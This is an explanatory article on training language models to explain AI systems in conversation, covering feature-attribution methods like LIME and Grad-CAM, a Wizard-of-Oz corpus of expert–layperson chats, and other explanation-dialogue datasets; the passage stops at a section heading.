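# Training language models to explain AI systems in conversation, using dialogues between experts and laypeople

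## What is a conversational explanation of an AI system?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that develops methods meant to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Most of these methods give the user a picture or a table of scores, with no follow-up. A conversational explanation is a dialogue of several turns in which a user asks questions about an AI system, or about such a picture or table, and gets answers tailored to those questions. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to get language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to answer users in these dialogues as a human expert would.

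An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into fixed categories, might label a photo of a cat "Siamese cat". Beside the label, the user might see a heatmap, which is the same photo under a coloured overlay, red around the head and blue towards the edges. The colours show how much each region of the photo contributed to the label, but a layperson might ask whether the camera measured the animal's heat. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, showed heatmaps like this to university students and staff, and several of them took the colours for temperature. One asked, "how will we know what is the animal or input simply based on heat?"

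The classifier here is the explained model, the system whose behaviour is being explained. The heatmap is a static explanation. An explanation method produces it once, and it cannot answer questions. Whoever replies to the user has to know about both the classifier and the heatmap. In the 2023 experiment, a human expert typed the replies. The longer-term aim is to replace the expert with an explainer model, a language model that talks with the user about the explained model. Newcomers easily confuse the classifier with the explanation method. One participant asked whether the classifier, a type of network called a Swin Transformer, "uses LIME model", when LIME was the method that had produced the heatmap.

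### What the static explanations compute

LIME is one of four methods that recur in this field. All four are feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It cuts the photo into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the classifier's probability of "Siamese cat" for every copy. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$ that predicts those probabilities from the patches left visible, by minimising

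$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for copy $z$, $z'$ is the list of visible patches, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy differs more from the original photo $x$. A cap on the number of patches keeps the result readable. The user sees the patches that supported the label, at most ten in the paper's image example, with the rest of the photo in grey. For a text classifier, the output is a short list of weighted words.

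Grad-CAM works from inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose last image-processing layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, which respond to things like object parts. The method calculates how strongly the score for "Siamese cat" would change if the values in a map changed, and averages this over the map to get one weight $\alpha_k$ for each map $A^k$. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets every negative value to zero:

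$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

The result is a small grid, 14 by 14 cells for one widely used network, which the software stretches over the photo as a heatmap. The heatmap leaves out evidence against the label because the software discards negative values. According to the original paper, the grid is also so coarse that the heatmap can locate a cat but leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

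Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that carries no information, such as a black image. It moves in small steps from the black image to the photo, measures at each step how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

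$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The pixel scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the photo and its output on the black image, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%, and the choice of baseline was still an open question. The user gets a map of single pixels. The method's inventors concede that it doesn't cover the interactions between input features or the logic of the network.

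SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the features as players and the prediction as the payout. The method divides the difference between this prediction and the average prediction fairly among the features. A feature's share, its Shapley value, is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join the game. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so in practice SHAP approximates these values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose approximations assume that the features are independent and the model is linear, assumptions that are unlikely to hold for the pixels in a photo.

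Even the colours in a visual explanation need explaining, because someone who has learned to read one kind of image can easily misread another. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used both Grad-CAM heatmaps and SHAP images with its participants. Blue in the heatmaps means that a region hardly mattered, while a blue pixel in the SHAP images means that the pixel counted against the label.

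### Why researchers proposed conversation

A better caption would answer the question about colour, and perhaps the one about heat, but its writer would still have to guess what else the reader does not know. Few people who write about heatmaps, for example, would think to add that the method involves no heat sensor. Zhang and colleagues (2023) point to research on the "curse of knowledge", in which experts who have fully absorbed a subject can no longer tell which parts of it are hard. Underestimating what readers know harms communication as much as overestimating it. The team's own experts often failed to anticipate what participants would ask.

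Users also want different things. An engineer may be looking for a bug, an applicant may want to contest a decision, and an auditor may need to check that a system complies with the law. One picture rarely meets all these needs. Some tools let users edit the input and see how the output changes, and studies have found that this helps understanding. But using these tools requires a rough idea of what inputs, outputs and attributions are, and they don't help someone who wants to know what an explanation method is.

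*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that users want conversational explanations. It draws on half-hour interviews with 26 people who regularly used explanation methods at work, all of whom had used methods like LIME and SHAP: 14 physician-researchers who worked with diagnostic models, and 12 policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME. None understood the inner workings of any other method, so those who used SHAP were reading its scores without knowing how they were calculated.

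Of the 26 interviewees, 25 disliked that they could not have a conversation with the explanation, 24 that they could not follow up on it, and 23 that they could not ask their own questions. When asked what would make explanations comfortable to use every day, 24 brought up interactive dialogue unprompted, and one of the other two favoured it when asked directly. Many pictured the model as a colleague they could ask for reasons.

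They also wanted such a dialogue to spare them from writing commands (24 of 26), report how accurate the explanation is (24), keep track of earlier turns (23), answer in real time (21), and choose the explanation method by itself (17). Answering in real time was difficult for some methods. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain a single prediction of a large image network with LIME.

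These figures show what the interviewees preferred, but nobody in the study tried a dialogue system, so the interviews don't show whether dialogue would have improved anyone's understanding. The interviewees also weren't laypeople. A doctor who works with SHAP has much more experience with AI explanations than the person who asks about the cat's heat. The demand for accuracy figures probably deserves as much attention as the demand for dialogue, because almost as many people raised it and making answers fluent doesn't meet it.

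*Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022) proposes a text-based conversational agent, called a Mediator, that stands between a user and a language-processing model. After the user gives the model an input and receives a prediction, the Mediator generates explanations of that prediction and discusses them with the user, who keeps asking questions until satisfied. The finished dialogue then serves as feedback for improving the model.

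The paper's example is a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, applied to a review that praises "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". If a user asks which words mattered most, the system runs a feature attribution, and the Mediator could reply that "best" and "unpredictable" did. Asking what would make the classifier get the review wrong triggers a search for an adversarial example, a small edit that flips the output. The Mediator could then reply that replacing "best" with "finest" changes the prediction to negative. Other questions call for the training examples that influenced the prediction, or for a counterfactual, which is a review altered so that it really does mean the opposite.

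People can take in only a few pieces of information at a time, so the Mediator should say little in each turn and leave room for the next question. Explanations in fluent prose tend to be more convincing than faithful to the model. Other methods are more faithful but harder to read, so the Mediator should use several kinds of explanation. It should also keep estimating what the user has understood, for example by testing whether they can predict the model's output on new inputs, an ability known as simulatability.

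*Mediators* proposed a design for the agent but did not implement it. It called training the agent "the most apparent open question", because hardly any dataset contained explanation dialogues. For first trials, it recommended Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which participants believe they are talking to a machine while a hidden human writes the replies.

### Three ways an answer can be wrong

Suppose an explainer model answers questions about the cat photo, and the heatmap is red over the whole head. The user asks what the classifier relied on, and the explainer model replies that it relied on the head, which agrees with the heatmap. But perhaps the training photos showed many Siamese cats on sofas, the classifier responded mainly to the sofa, and the heatmap didn't show this. The answer is then wrong because the heatmap is wrong, and careful wording can't fix that. Method faithfulness is the question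 of whether a static explanation, such as the heatmap, reflects what the explained model really does.

LIME fits a linear model, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier behaves very irregularly even for inputs close to the photo. Patches also cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", for example, no single patch is responsible. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in it that users should not overlook. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that static explanations do not always reflect the classifier. They avoided the problem in their user study by selecting images on which the more accurate classifiers also had the more reasonable explanations.

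Now suppose the explainer model replies that the classifier recognised the cat's blue eyes. The heatmap doesn't support this answer, because it is red over the entire head and its grid is too coarse to single out the eyes. The answer sounds expert, and Siamese cats do have blue eyes, but it lacks response faithfulness, which requires an answer to state what the static explanation or tool output shows and add nothing unsupported. Even if the classifier did use the eyes, the answer would still be bad, because the heatmap doesn't show that it did.

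Finally, the explainer model might confirm the user's suspicion that red marks the warmest parts of the cat. This is false of every Grad-CAM heatmap, so the reply fails on factual correctness, the truth of general statements such as those about how a method works.

Researchers often use "faithful" without saying which of these they mean. Feldhus and colleagues use it for the match between an explanation and the explained model. Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of hallucination, the usual term for untrue or unfounded output from a language model. Factuality hallucinations are false or invented statements, while faithfulness hallucinations are statements unrelated to the instructions or the context. The second kind is closer to response faithfulness, but the filter they built for their training data targeted only factuality hallucinations. These errors also require different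 checks. Someone can disprove the claim about warmth with a textbook and the claim about the eyes by looking at the heatmap. Discovering the sofa's role requires experimenting on the classifier, for example by covering the sofa and running the classifier again.

### What a builder can do with recorded dialogues

Human experts face the same questions, and the builder of an explainer model can use records of their conversations with laypeople in three ways. The builder can fine-tune an existing language model on the records, which means training it further until its replies resemble the experts'. They can also include examples from the records in a prompt, the text that precedes the user's question. This requires only one or two conversations and leaves the model unchanged. Finally, they can test a model by giving it a layperson's questions and comparing its replies with what the expert wrote.

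A dialogue used to train or prompt a model cannot also be a fair test of that model, so a small corpus leaves few conversations for each purpose. The main collection of experts explaining AI explanations to laypeople holds 60 conversations. Zhang and colleagues judged in 2025 that this was too few for training, so they used the conversations for prompts, validation and testing.

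## How are conversations between AI experts and laypeople collected?

The 60 conversations come from the 2023 experiment in which university students and staff asked about heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues ran it as a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which participants believed they were writing to a program while machine learning experts typed the replies. They used this setup because people may write differently to a program than to a person, and an explainer model will have to answer the kind of messages people write to a program.

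### The 2023 collection, step by step

The team recruited 120 people at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore by advertising on an online forum and emailing students and staff across departments. All of them were at least 21, spoke fluent English and had never been involved in research on explainable AI. Of these, 55 came from the humanities (which included psychology and economics), 26 from the sciences, 23 from business and 16 from engineering. Engineering included computer science, so some participants probably knew more about machine learning than most laypeople. Half of the participants had a conversation with an expert, while the other half, the control group, read the same material alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

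Participants first signed a consent form that described the study's aims, procedure and payment and guaranteed that their data would stay anonymous and confidential. An email then directed them to the website that hosted the whole study. Before the conversation, they took a test with five photos. For each photo, they saw explanations of three classifiers that had all given it the same label, and picked the classifier they expected to be most accurate on new photos. They also answered 13 questions about how well they understood the explanations, how useful they found them and how much they trusted them.

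The left side of the chat page described the task, the classifier and the explanation method, then showed a photo, the classifier's label for it, the static explanation and a short text about that explanation. The right side was a chat window where the participant could ask anything about the material on the left.

Zhang and colleagues write that the experts answered questions faithfully from their own knowledge and tried to help the user understand the explanation gradually. They don't mention a script, give the number of experts, or report whether anyone told the participants afterwards that a human had written the replies.

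The photo discussed in the chat was never one of the five test photos, but the explanation method was the same. Participants took the same test again after the conversation, so an expert who had discussed a test photo could have given away the answer. Using a different photo makes a better score stronger evidence that the participant had learned to read this kind of explanation. Participants who had chatted improved, while the control group hardly changed. Each participant received $10 at the end.

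### How much text the corpus contains

Thirty of the conversations are about LIME and 30 are about Grad-CAM. They average 27.4 turns (messages from either side) of about 14.4 words each, or about 1,640 turns and 24,000 words in total. The word counts may be slightly too high because the 2023 paper measures turns in tokens, the units into which language software splits text, and some tokens are only parts of words.

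If the two sides alternated, the experts wrote about 820 of these messages, and only those are examples of how a model should reply. At 27 messages in 15 minutes, each message took about half a minute, so the replies are short. A language model fine-tuned on them could probably learn to give a little information at a time, as the experts do. It could hardly learn machine learning from them, and they cover only two explanation methods.

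Testing leaves even fewer conversations for training. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reserved 42 of the conversations for testing and ten for choosing settings during development (validation). They used the remaining eight as examples in prompts. For training, they had a language model write 2,000 conversations per round, over 30 times as many as in the whole corpus.

The 60 human conversations took about 15 hours of chatting. At the same rate, 2,000 conversations would take 500 hours of experts' time and $20,000 in payments to participants, not counting recruitment costs. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but a company that trains language models could afford it.

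### What the participants asked

The participants asked 397 questions, which the team sorted into six types. The 2023 paper gives the number of types as four in one place. Zhang (2024) corrects this error to six in *User-Centered Dialogue Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic concepts of explanation methods | 95 | Does LIME work without the internet? |
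| How explanation methods work | 91 | Why did LIME leave out parts of the leopard? |
| Basic concepts in machine learning | 85 | What is a deep learning model? |
| Uses, performance and limits of machine learning models | 68 | Where do people use this classifier in practice? |
| Other explanations | 42 | What happens with a photo of both fish and humans? |
| Reading the diagram | 16 | What are the yellow lines in the LIME image? |

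Only 4% of the questions were about reading the picture. Almost half (186) were about explanation methods in general, and another 153 were about machine learning. An explainer model that could only describe heatmaps would fail to answer most of the questions.

Some questions were hard. For example, one participant observed that the classifier and the explanation model seemed to be trained separately, and asked how anyone could be sure that both followed the same logic. This is the problem of method faithfulness, and nobody can be sure without further tests.

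Zhang and colleagues take the low number of questions about reading the diagram as a sign that the images were fairly easy to understand. But someone who believes that red means warm has no reason to ask what red means, so a misreading can keep this number low.

### Two misconceptions

Several participants believed that red meant warm. One thought that Grad-CAM was a way to capture living matter, which gives off more heat. Another noticed that an animal in a picture gives off no heat and asked how anyone could have measured it. Participants also asked why non-living objects were warmer than their surroundings. One asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?"

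These questions are reasonable if the user thinks a heatmap shows temperature. A good answer has to correct that assumption first, because a literal answer can be accurate and still leave the user confused. For example, suppose a user asks why a rock in the photo is so warm, and the explainer model replies that this region contributed strongly to the label. Even if the reply is correct, the user could now believe that the classifier relied on the rock's temperature.

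The other recurring mistake was to confuse the explanation method with the classifier. One participant asked whether the model used the explanation method to decide what was in the picture. But the classifier gives the photo the same label whether or not anyone runs LIME on it. The confusion matters because someone who makes this mistake will also take the heatmap for the classifier's actual reasoning, and is unlikely to wonder whether the heatmap could be wrong.

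Experts probably could not have written such questions themselves, because of the curse of knowledge. They are so used to the word "heatmap" that it no longer makes them think of heat. To come up with the question about the sensor, an expert would have to imagine believing that there was one.

The chat page described the explanation method and the explanation in words, but participants with that text in front of them still asked what an explanation method was. Many questions also depend on the previous answer, so a list written in advance cannot include them. If an expert mentions "perturbations of images", the participant may ask what that means. One participant asked for an explanation suited to a five-year-old.

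### What a dialogue system would need

Zhang and colleagues used these conversations to derive three requirements for a system that could replace the expert. It needs extensive knowledge of AI and of explanation methods, including their practical uses and limitations. It should also produce new explanations on request, such as an explanation for a changed input when a user asks how the change would affect the output. Finally, it has to interpret diagrams, for example to say which parts of an animal are inside the yellow line in a LIME image.

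Judging by the table, general knowledge would cover about 85% of the questions, which probably makes the other two requirements look less important than they are. The question about the leopard counts as one about how the method works, but nobody can answer it properly without looking at the image. New explanations require someone to run the classifier, because training on dialogues cannot teach a language model what a particular classifier would do with a photo of fish and humans.

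All three requirements are about answering questions. Feldhus (2024), who also co-wrote *Mediators*, argues that existing conversational explanation systems ignore the context and often amount to question answering, in which the user requests an explanation and the system provides it. He thinks a natural explanatory dialogue also needs features of tutoring and a system that sometimes takes the initiative. The questions about heat support his view, because a tutor would notice the mistaken belief behind them.

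The list also doesn't require reporting how reliable a static explanation is, which nearly all the professionals Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted to know.

### What the corpus lacks

The corpus contains no misleading explanations, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose examples with reasonable ones. The experts therefore had little reason to warn participants that a heatmap was wrong. If the classifier had actually relied on the sofa behind the Siamese cat, the right answer would have been to give such a warning, but a model trained on this corpus would have no example of one. It might even learn to describe every heatmap as reliable. The team left less reliable explanations to future work.

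All the participants came from one university, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people of other ages and cultures might ask for clarification differently. The participants were also not personally affected by whether a classifier recognised a cat, whereas someone who has been refused a loan would probably ask what to change or how to appeal.

The corpus also includes no conversations about language models. The explained models are all image classifiers, and a separate method produces the explanation. Users can ask a chatbot directly for its reasons, but they may not be able to tell whether those reasons led to its answer. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) gives the example of David, a fictional user based on earlier research, who is planning a trip with a language model. The assistant recommends a destination and, when David asks why, cites his earlier remarks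 that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. The reason sounds right, but David cannot tell whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. Recordings of experts helping people through this kind of doubt would be valuable.

### Newer recordings

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that their 60 conversations were the only dataset of this kind they knew of. As of October 2026, there appears to be no newer public corpus of experts explaining AI systems to laypeople, although a small one would be easy to miss. Two newer collections nearly fit this description.

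One set of conversations is a by-product of the 2025 user study, in which 40 people talked to one of two language models about static explanations. The conversations average 22.8 turns and contain 358 questions: 87 about general concepts, 168 about the explanation on the screen, and 103 about things beyond it, such as other methods or other images. The questions were asked by laypeople and cover Integrated Gradients and SHAP as well as LIME and Grad-CAM. Because the language models wrote the answers, they don't show how an expert would explain.

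The other is a set of 39 interviews from Poland. In *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms*, Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues (2024) showed people slides that explained a classifier of edible and inedible mushrooms. The slides used SHAP, LIME, rules that are sufficient for a prediction, and changes that would reverse it. The participants were 13 certified mushroom experts, eight students with a background in computing, and 18 students of the social sciences and humanities. They thought aloud while answering questions about the slides.

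In these interviews, the researcher asks the questions and the participant tries to interpret the explanation, so a model cannot learn from them how to answer a layperson. But the interviews show in detail how people interpret explanations. The team tagged the transcripts so readers can match remarks to the slides they refer to, and suggests using the material to train conversational agents that work with both text and images.

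### Choices for a new collection

More conversations could be recorded with real laypeople, or with actors or researchers who follow a script. Actors and researchers are easier to schedule and can ask every expert the same questions, but whoever writes the script knows enough about AI that it is hard for them to predict what a layperson would ask. A reasonable compromise would be to build scripts from the 397 recorded questions and have real laypeople ask the follow-up questions. It would also help to record who the laypeople are. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a systematic literature review, reports that Wizard-of-Oz studies often don't specify the role of their users.

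The experts' instructions matter just as much. The 2023 experts' task was to answer questions, so a model trained on their replies will mainly learn to do that. If the model should also check what the user has understood, or bring up a likely misconception unprompted, the experts have to do this in the recordings.

Typed chat is easy to record and resembles the way people use a chatbot, but it leaves out much of what speech conveys. Mathur and Desai argue that timing, tone and the repair of misunderstandings shape how people take an explanation. In one of their scenarios, a 72-year-old woman asks her health app what problem it has detected and gets a single message full of accurate clinical figures. She reads it twice, puts the phone down and never mentions it to her doctor. A person explaining the same figures aloud might have heard her hesitate. The scenario is invented, and the paper includes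 no measurements of how much speech would help.

Collecting spoken conversations also takes more work than collecting typed ones. Bobek and colleagues recorded their interviews with software that transcribed them automatically, then corrected the terminology by hand. For in-person sessions, they also had to identify who was speaking. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, the expert's voice would reveal that a human was answering unless software turned typed replies into speech.

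Misleading explanations would probably be the most valuable addition to a new collection. To include them, the collectors need a classifier whose faults they know. For example, they could train one on photos in which every Siamese cat sits on a sofa, and select heatmaps that fail to show the sofa's influence. They would have to decide whether to tell the experts about this flaw. An expert who doesn't know about it may well defend the heatmap, and a model trained on the conversation would learn to do the same.

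Several experts could also answer each question. The existing corpus has one expert reply per message, so a test that compares a model's wording with the expert's can penalise a good answer for using different words. Collecting several replies would show how much experts' answers vary and where they disagree about the facts. The participant responds to only one reply, so the conversation continues only from that one, but the others can serve as alternative answers to the same message.

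Other researchers can use the dialogues only if participants consent to sharing them. Zhang and colleagues guaranteed confidentiality and did not announce a public release in their 2023 paper. Bobek and colleagues asked participants in advance for permission to publish the transcripts and other data after anonymisation, then placed them in Zenodo, a public research repository. They left the transcripts in Polish so that other researchers can make new translations as translation software improves. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants think they are talking to a machine when they are talking to a person, so the researchers should reveal the deception at the end and ask again for permission to publish.

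## What do other recorded explanation dialogues show about explaining well?

Recordings of experts explaining AI systems are scarce, but researchers have collected several hundred dialogues in which people explain other topics, such as black holes and origami. A language model might learn from these dialogues when to ask what the listener already knows, how much to say at once, and what to do when the listener is lost, but it could not learn what a heatmap means.

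### One expert and five listeners

*Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) presents the 5-Levels corpus, which is compiled from a *Wired* video series. In each video, an expert explains one topic to a child, then a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. The corpus has 65 dialogues with 1,550 turns in total, and its 13 topics include gravity, origami, blockchain and machine learning.

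The expert and the topic stay the same within a video, so differences between its five dialogues mostly come from the listener. In dialogues with children, 34.0% of all turns gave information, compared with 52.9% in dialogues with colleagues. Questions that check the listener's knowledge, such as whether they have heard of a term, became rarer as the listener's expertise increased. In dialogues with colleagues, 30.9% of turns were about a related topic rather than the main one, compared with 8.4% in dialogues with children.

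The experts used about a fifth of their turns to test what the explainee (the person receiving the explanation) already knew or had understood so far. Explainees asked for an explanation in only 12.5% of their turns. The experts led these conversations, so 5-Levels has examples of explainers taking the initiative, which the heatmap corpus may lack.

The setting probably encouraged this behaviour, because the expert and explainee had met in a studio to discuss a fixed topic. Only five of the dialogues are about machine learning, and those cover the field in general. An explainer model has to discuss one particular output, with a static explanation on the screen that could be misleading.

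### Three labels for every turn

Five freelancers gave every turn three labels. The first is the turn's topic, which can be the main topic, a subtopic, a related topic, or none of these. The second is the dialogue act, which is what the turn does in the conversation. A turn can ask a check question, a what/how question or another question; give a confirming, disconfirming or other answer; make an agreeing, disagreeing or informing statement; or be labelled "other". The third is the explanation move, which is what the turn contributes to the explanation. The table gives the ten moves and how often each side made them.

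| Explanation move | What the speaker does | Explainers' turns | Explainees' turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prior knowledge | Checks what the listener already knows | 14.1% | 0.1% |
| Test understanding | Checks whether the listener understood the explanation | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Provide explanation | Explains a concept or topic | 51.8% | 35.5% |
| Request explanation | Asks the listener to explain something | 5.9% | 12.5% |
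| Signal understanding | Indicates that the last turn was clear | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Signal non-understanding | Indicates that the last turn was unclear | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Provide feedback | Responds to what the listener said, for example by correcting an error | 7.7% | 29.5% |
| Provide assessment | Assesses the listener by rephrasing their words or giving a hint | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Provide extra information | Adds something to complete the listener's understanding | 3.3% | 2.9% |
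| Other | Makes any other move, such as an introduction | 4.1% | 3.6% |

In an invented conversation about the cat photo, the label "main topic" might apply to how the classifier recognises a cat, and "related topic" to the heatmap.

| Turn | Topic | Dialogue act | Explanation move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert asks whether the user has heard of image classifiers. | Main topic | Check question | Test prior knowledge |
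| The user believes they are programs that name what is in a photo. | Main topic | Informing statement | Provide explanation |
| The expert adds that the program learned this from many labelled photos. | Subtopic | Informing statement | Provide extra information |
| The user asks what made the cat's head so warm. | Related topic | What/how question | Request explanation |
| The expert replies that nobody measured heat, and that red marks the regions that contributed most to the label. | Related topic | Informing statement | Provide feedback |
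| The user says that this makes sense. | No topic | Agreeing statement | Signal understanding |
| The expert asks what it would mean if the sofa were blue. | Related topic | What/how question | Test understanding |
| The user answers that the sofa would hardly have mattered. | Related topic | Other answer | Provide explanation |

The fifth turn corrects an error and also explains the colours. Annotators had to choose one move per turn, so someone else could reasonably label it "provide explanation". The labels don't record whether a turn is true. If the expert had replied that the head is the warmest part of a cat, the turn would still count as an informing statement about a related topic.

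Such ambiguities lowered the agreement between annotators. Wachsmuth and Alshomary measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. κ was 0.35 for the topic relation, 0.49 for dialogue acts and 0.43 for explanation moves. To get one label per turn, the researchers combined the five votes with a method that gives more weight to reliable annotators.

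They then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the labels, testing it each time on a topic left out of training. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the model's predictions of a label that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and averaged this over all labels. The best version, which also used the earlier turns and their predicted labels, scored 0.52 for topics, 0.47 for acts and 0.43 for moves. It recognised "provide explanation" well (0.84), but scored only 0.27 for "test understanding" and 0.21 for "signal non-understanding". Those two moves matter most for adapting to a listener, but the whole corpus contains only 56 and 17 examples of them.

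### What teachers saw in the same videos

Anagnostopoulou, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM-based Assessment of Teaching Acts in Expert-led Explanatory Dialogues*, doubled the collection to 130 dialogues on 26 topics and had it labeled by trained teachers. The teachers marked passages within a turn, so one turn could contain several teaching acts. The nine acts in this corpus, ReWIRED, come from research on teaching and include giving the student a puzzle to explore, looking for gaps in their knowledge, comparing the concept with related ones, and applying it to situations outside the lesson. An explainer model would need to help users apply concepts in this way if they are to read new heatmaps on their own.

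The teachers didn't agree much more than the freelancers had (κ of 0.44). To settle disagreements, the team added labels from non-experts as a third opinion. Language models reproduced the resulting labels better after fine-tuning than from a prompt. With three examples in the prompt, the best large model reached an average F1 of 0.76. A fine-tuned BERT reached 0.84, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reached 0.99. The first ReWIRED paper, *Towards Modeling and Evaluating Instructional Explanations in Teacher-Student Dialogues* (Feldhus, 2024), had also found that a fine-tuned BERT did better than prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

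If two teachers often disagree about a passage, a model that scores 0.99 at matching the final labels has probably learned patterns specific to this dataset as well as something about teaching. Testing the model on conversations from another source would show how much of its skill transfers.

ReWIRED also includes quality measures taken from teaching research. Some concern form, such as the number of difficult words, and others concern function, such as whether the teacher states a rule before giving an example, addresses common misconceptions, or says how an analogy relates to the concept. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues found that a language model judge was better than simple counts at measuring how well an explanation's function suited the learner's level. The measure for misconceptions would be especially useful for explanations of AI, because many people think that red means warm.

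### Everyday explanations, and how often they fail

Experts rarely fail visibly on camera, so *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (Alshomary, Lange and colleagues, 2024) looks for failed explanations in "Explain Like I am Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers took the most-discussed threads of each month from 2019 to 2021 and extracted exchanges of at least six turns between the asker and one answerer. This gave 399 dialogues about 204 questions, with 3,457 turns in total.

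Three annotators applied the 5-Levels labels and rated each dialogue from 1 (no understanding visible) to 5 (understanding clearly visible). About a quarter of the dialogues scored 1 and another quarter scored 5. Agreement on explanation moves was much higher (κ = 0.73) than for 5-Levels.

People on Reddit rarely tested what others knew or understood. Tests of prior knowledge made up 0.5% of all turns, compared with 7.2% in 5-Levels, and tests of understanding made up 0.5%, compared with 3.6%. Signals of non-understanding were almost three times as common on Reddit as in 5-Levels (3.1% compared with 1.1%). Disagreement was also more common on Reddit, with 450 disagreeing statements (13% of all turns), compared with 12 in the whole 5-Levels corpus.

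The dialogues with more checking scored lower. The lowest-scoring dialogues contained 53% of the 17 turns that tested understanding and 59% of the 17 that tested prior knowledge. Alshomary and colleagues suspect that explainers only began to check once their explanation had failed. That is plausible, but 17 turns of each kind are too few to settle it. Either way, counting moves in successful and failed dialogues cannot show which moves cause success.

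The team also tried to predict the ratings automatically, using two language models built for long texts. Always guessing the average score gives a root mean squared error, a measure that penalises large errors heavily, of 1.60 points. Longformer reduced this error to 1.34, and a hierarchical transformer, which processes a long text in segments, reduced it to 1.42. Adding all three labels to every turn lowered the hierarchical transformer's error to 1.30 with human labels and 1.28 with automatic ones, but helped Longformer little.

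At best, the predictions were off by an average of 1.05 points on a five-point scale. This might be accurate enough to flag dialogues that are going badly, but it is too crude to choose between two decent answers. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings themselves are guesses by people who read the dialogues afterwards. A dialogue could easily get a 5 even if the listener thanks the explainer politely and leaves with a misconception.

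### When the listener disagrees

An AI system's users may be more like Reddit users who argue back than like the polite guests of a video series. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) includes argument in its model of explanation. The team labelled 398 dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and Supreme Court transcripts, and derived rules for which kind of turn can follow which.

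In these rules, a dialogue opens with a question or an explanation. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. The explainee can then accept the explanation, dispute it, or ask a follow-up question, which leads to a further explanation. A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation, where either side can make counterarguments or concede. The explanation can continue afterwards. A question about a new topic starts a new dialogue. The team compared these rules with Walton's earlier theoretical model, which included a stage where the explainer examines whether the explainee has understood. The 2019 rules have no such stage, so an explainer who follows them can finish as soon as the explainee says yes.

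To test the rules, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes, with help from a software agent. The agent predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's moves and gaze, and a hidden human put the predictions into words. In one exchange, the agent predicted a route through Atlanta because the opponent kept looking at it. The player objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The agent agreed and made a new prediction from the opponent's latest gaze.

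Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the rules. The setup made this likely, because the hidden human followed the rules and ended any dialogue in which the player made a move the rules didn't allow. The other five broke the rules because moves overlapped, for example when a player began to argue before the previous exchange had finished.

The El Paso exchange is closer to explaining AI than anything in 5-Levels, because the system was explaining its own prediction and the user had reason to doubt it. An explainer model should concede when the user points out something the evidence supports, but it shouldn't accept that red means warm just because the user insists. Existing chatbot logs may not help much with this, because Madumal and colleagues found hardly any arguments in the conversations between people and chatbots, although most kinds of conversation between humans contained them.

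### GPT-4 and the experts of 5-Levels

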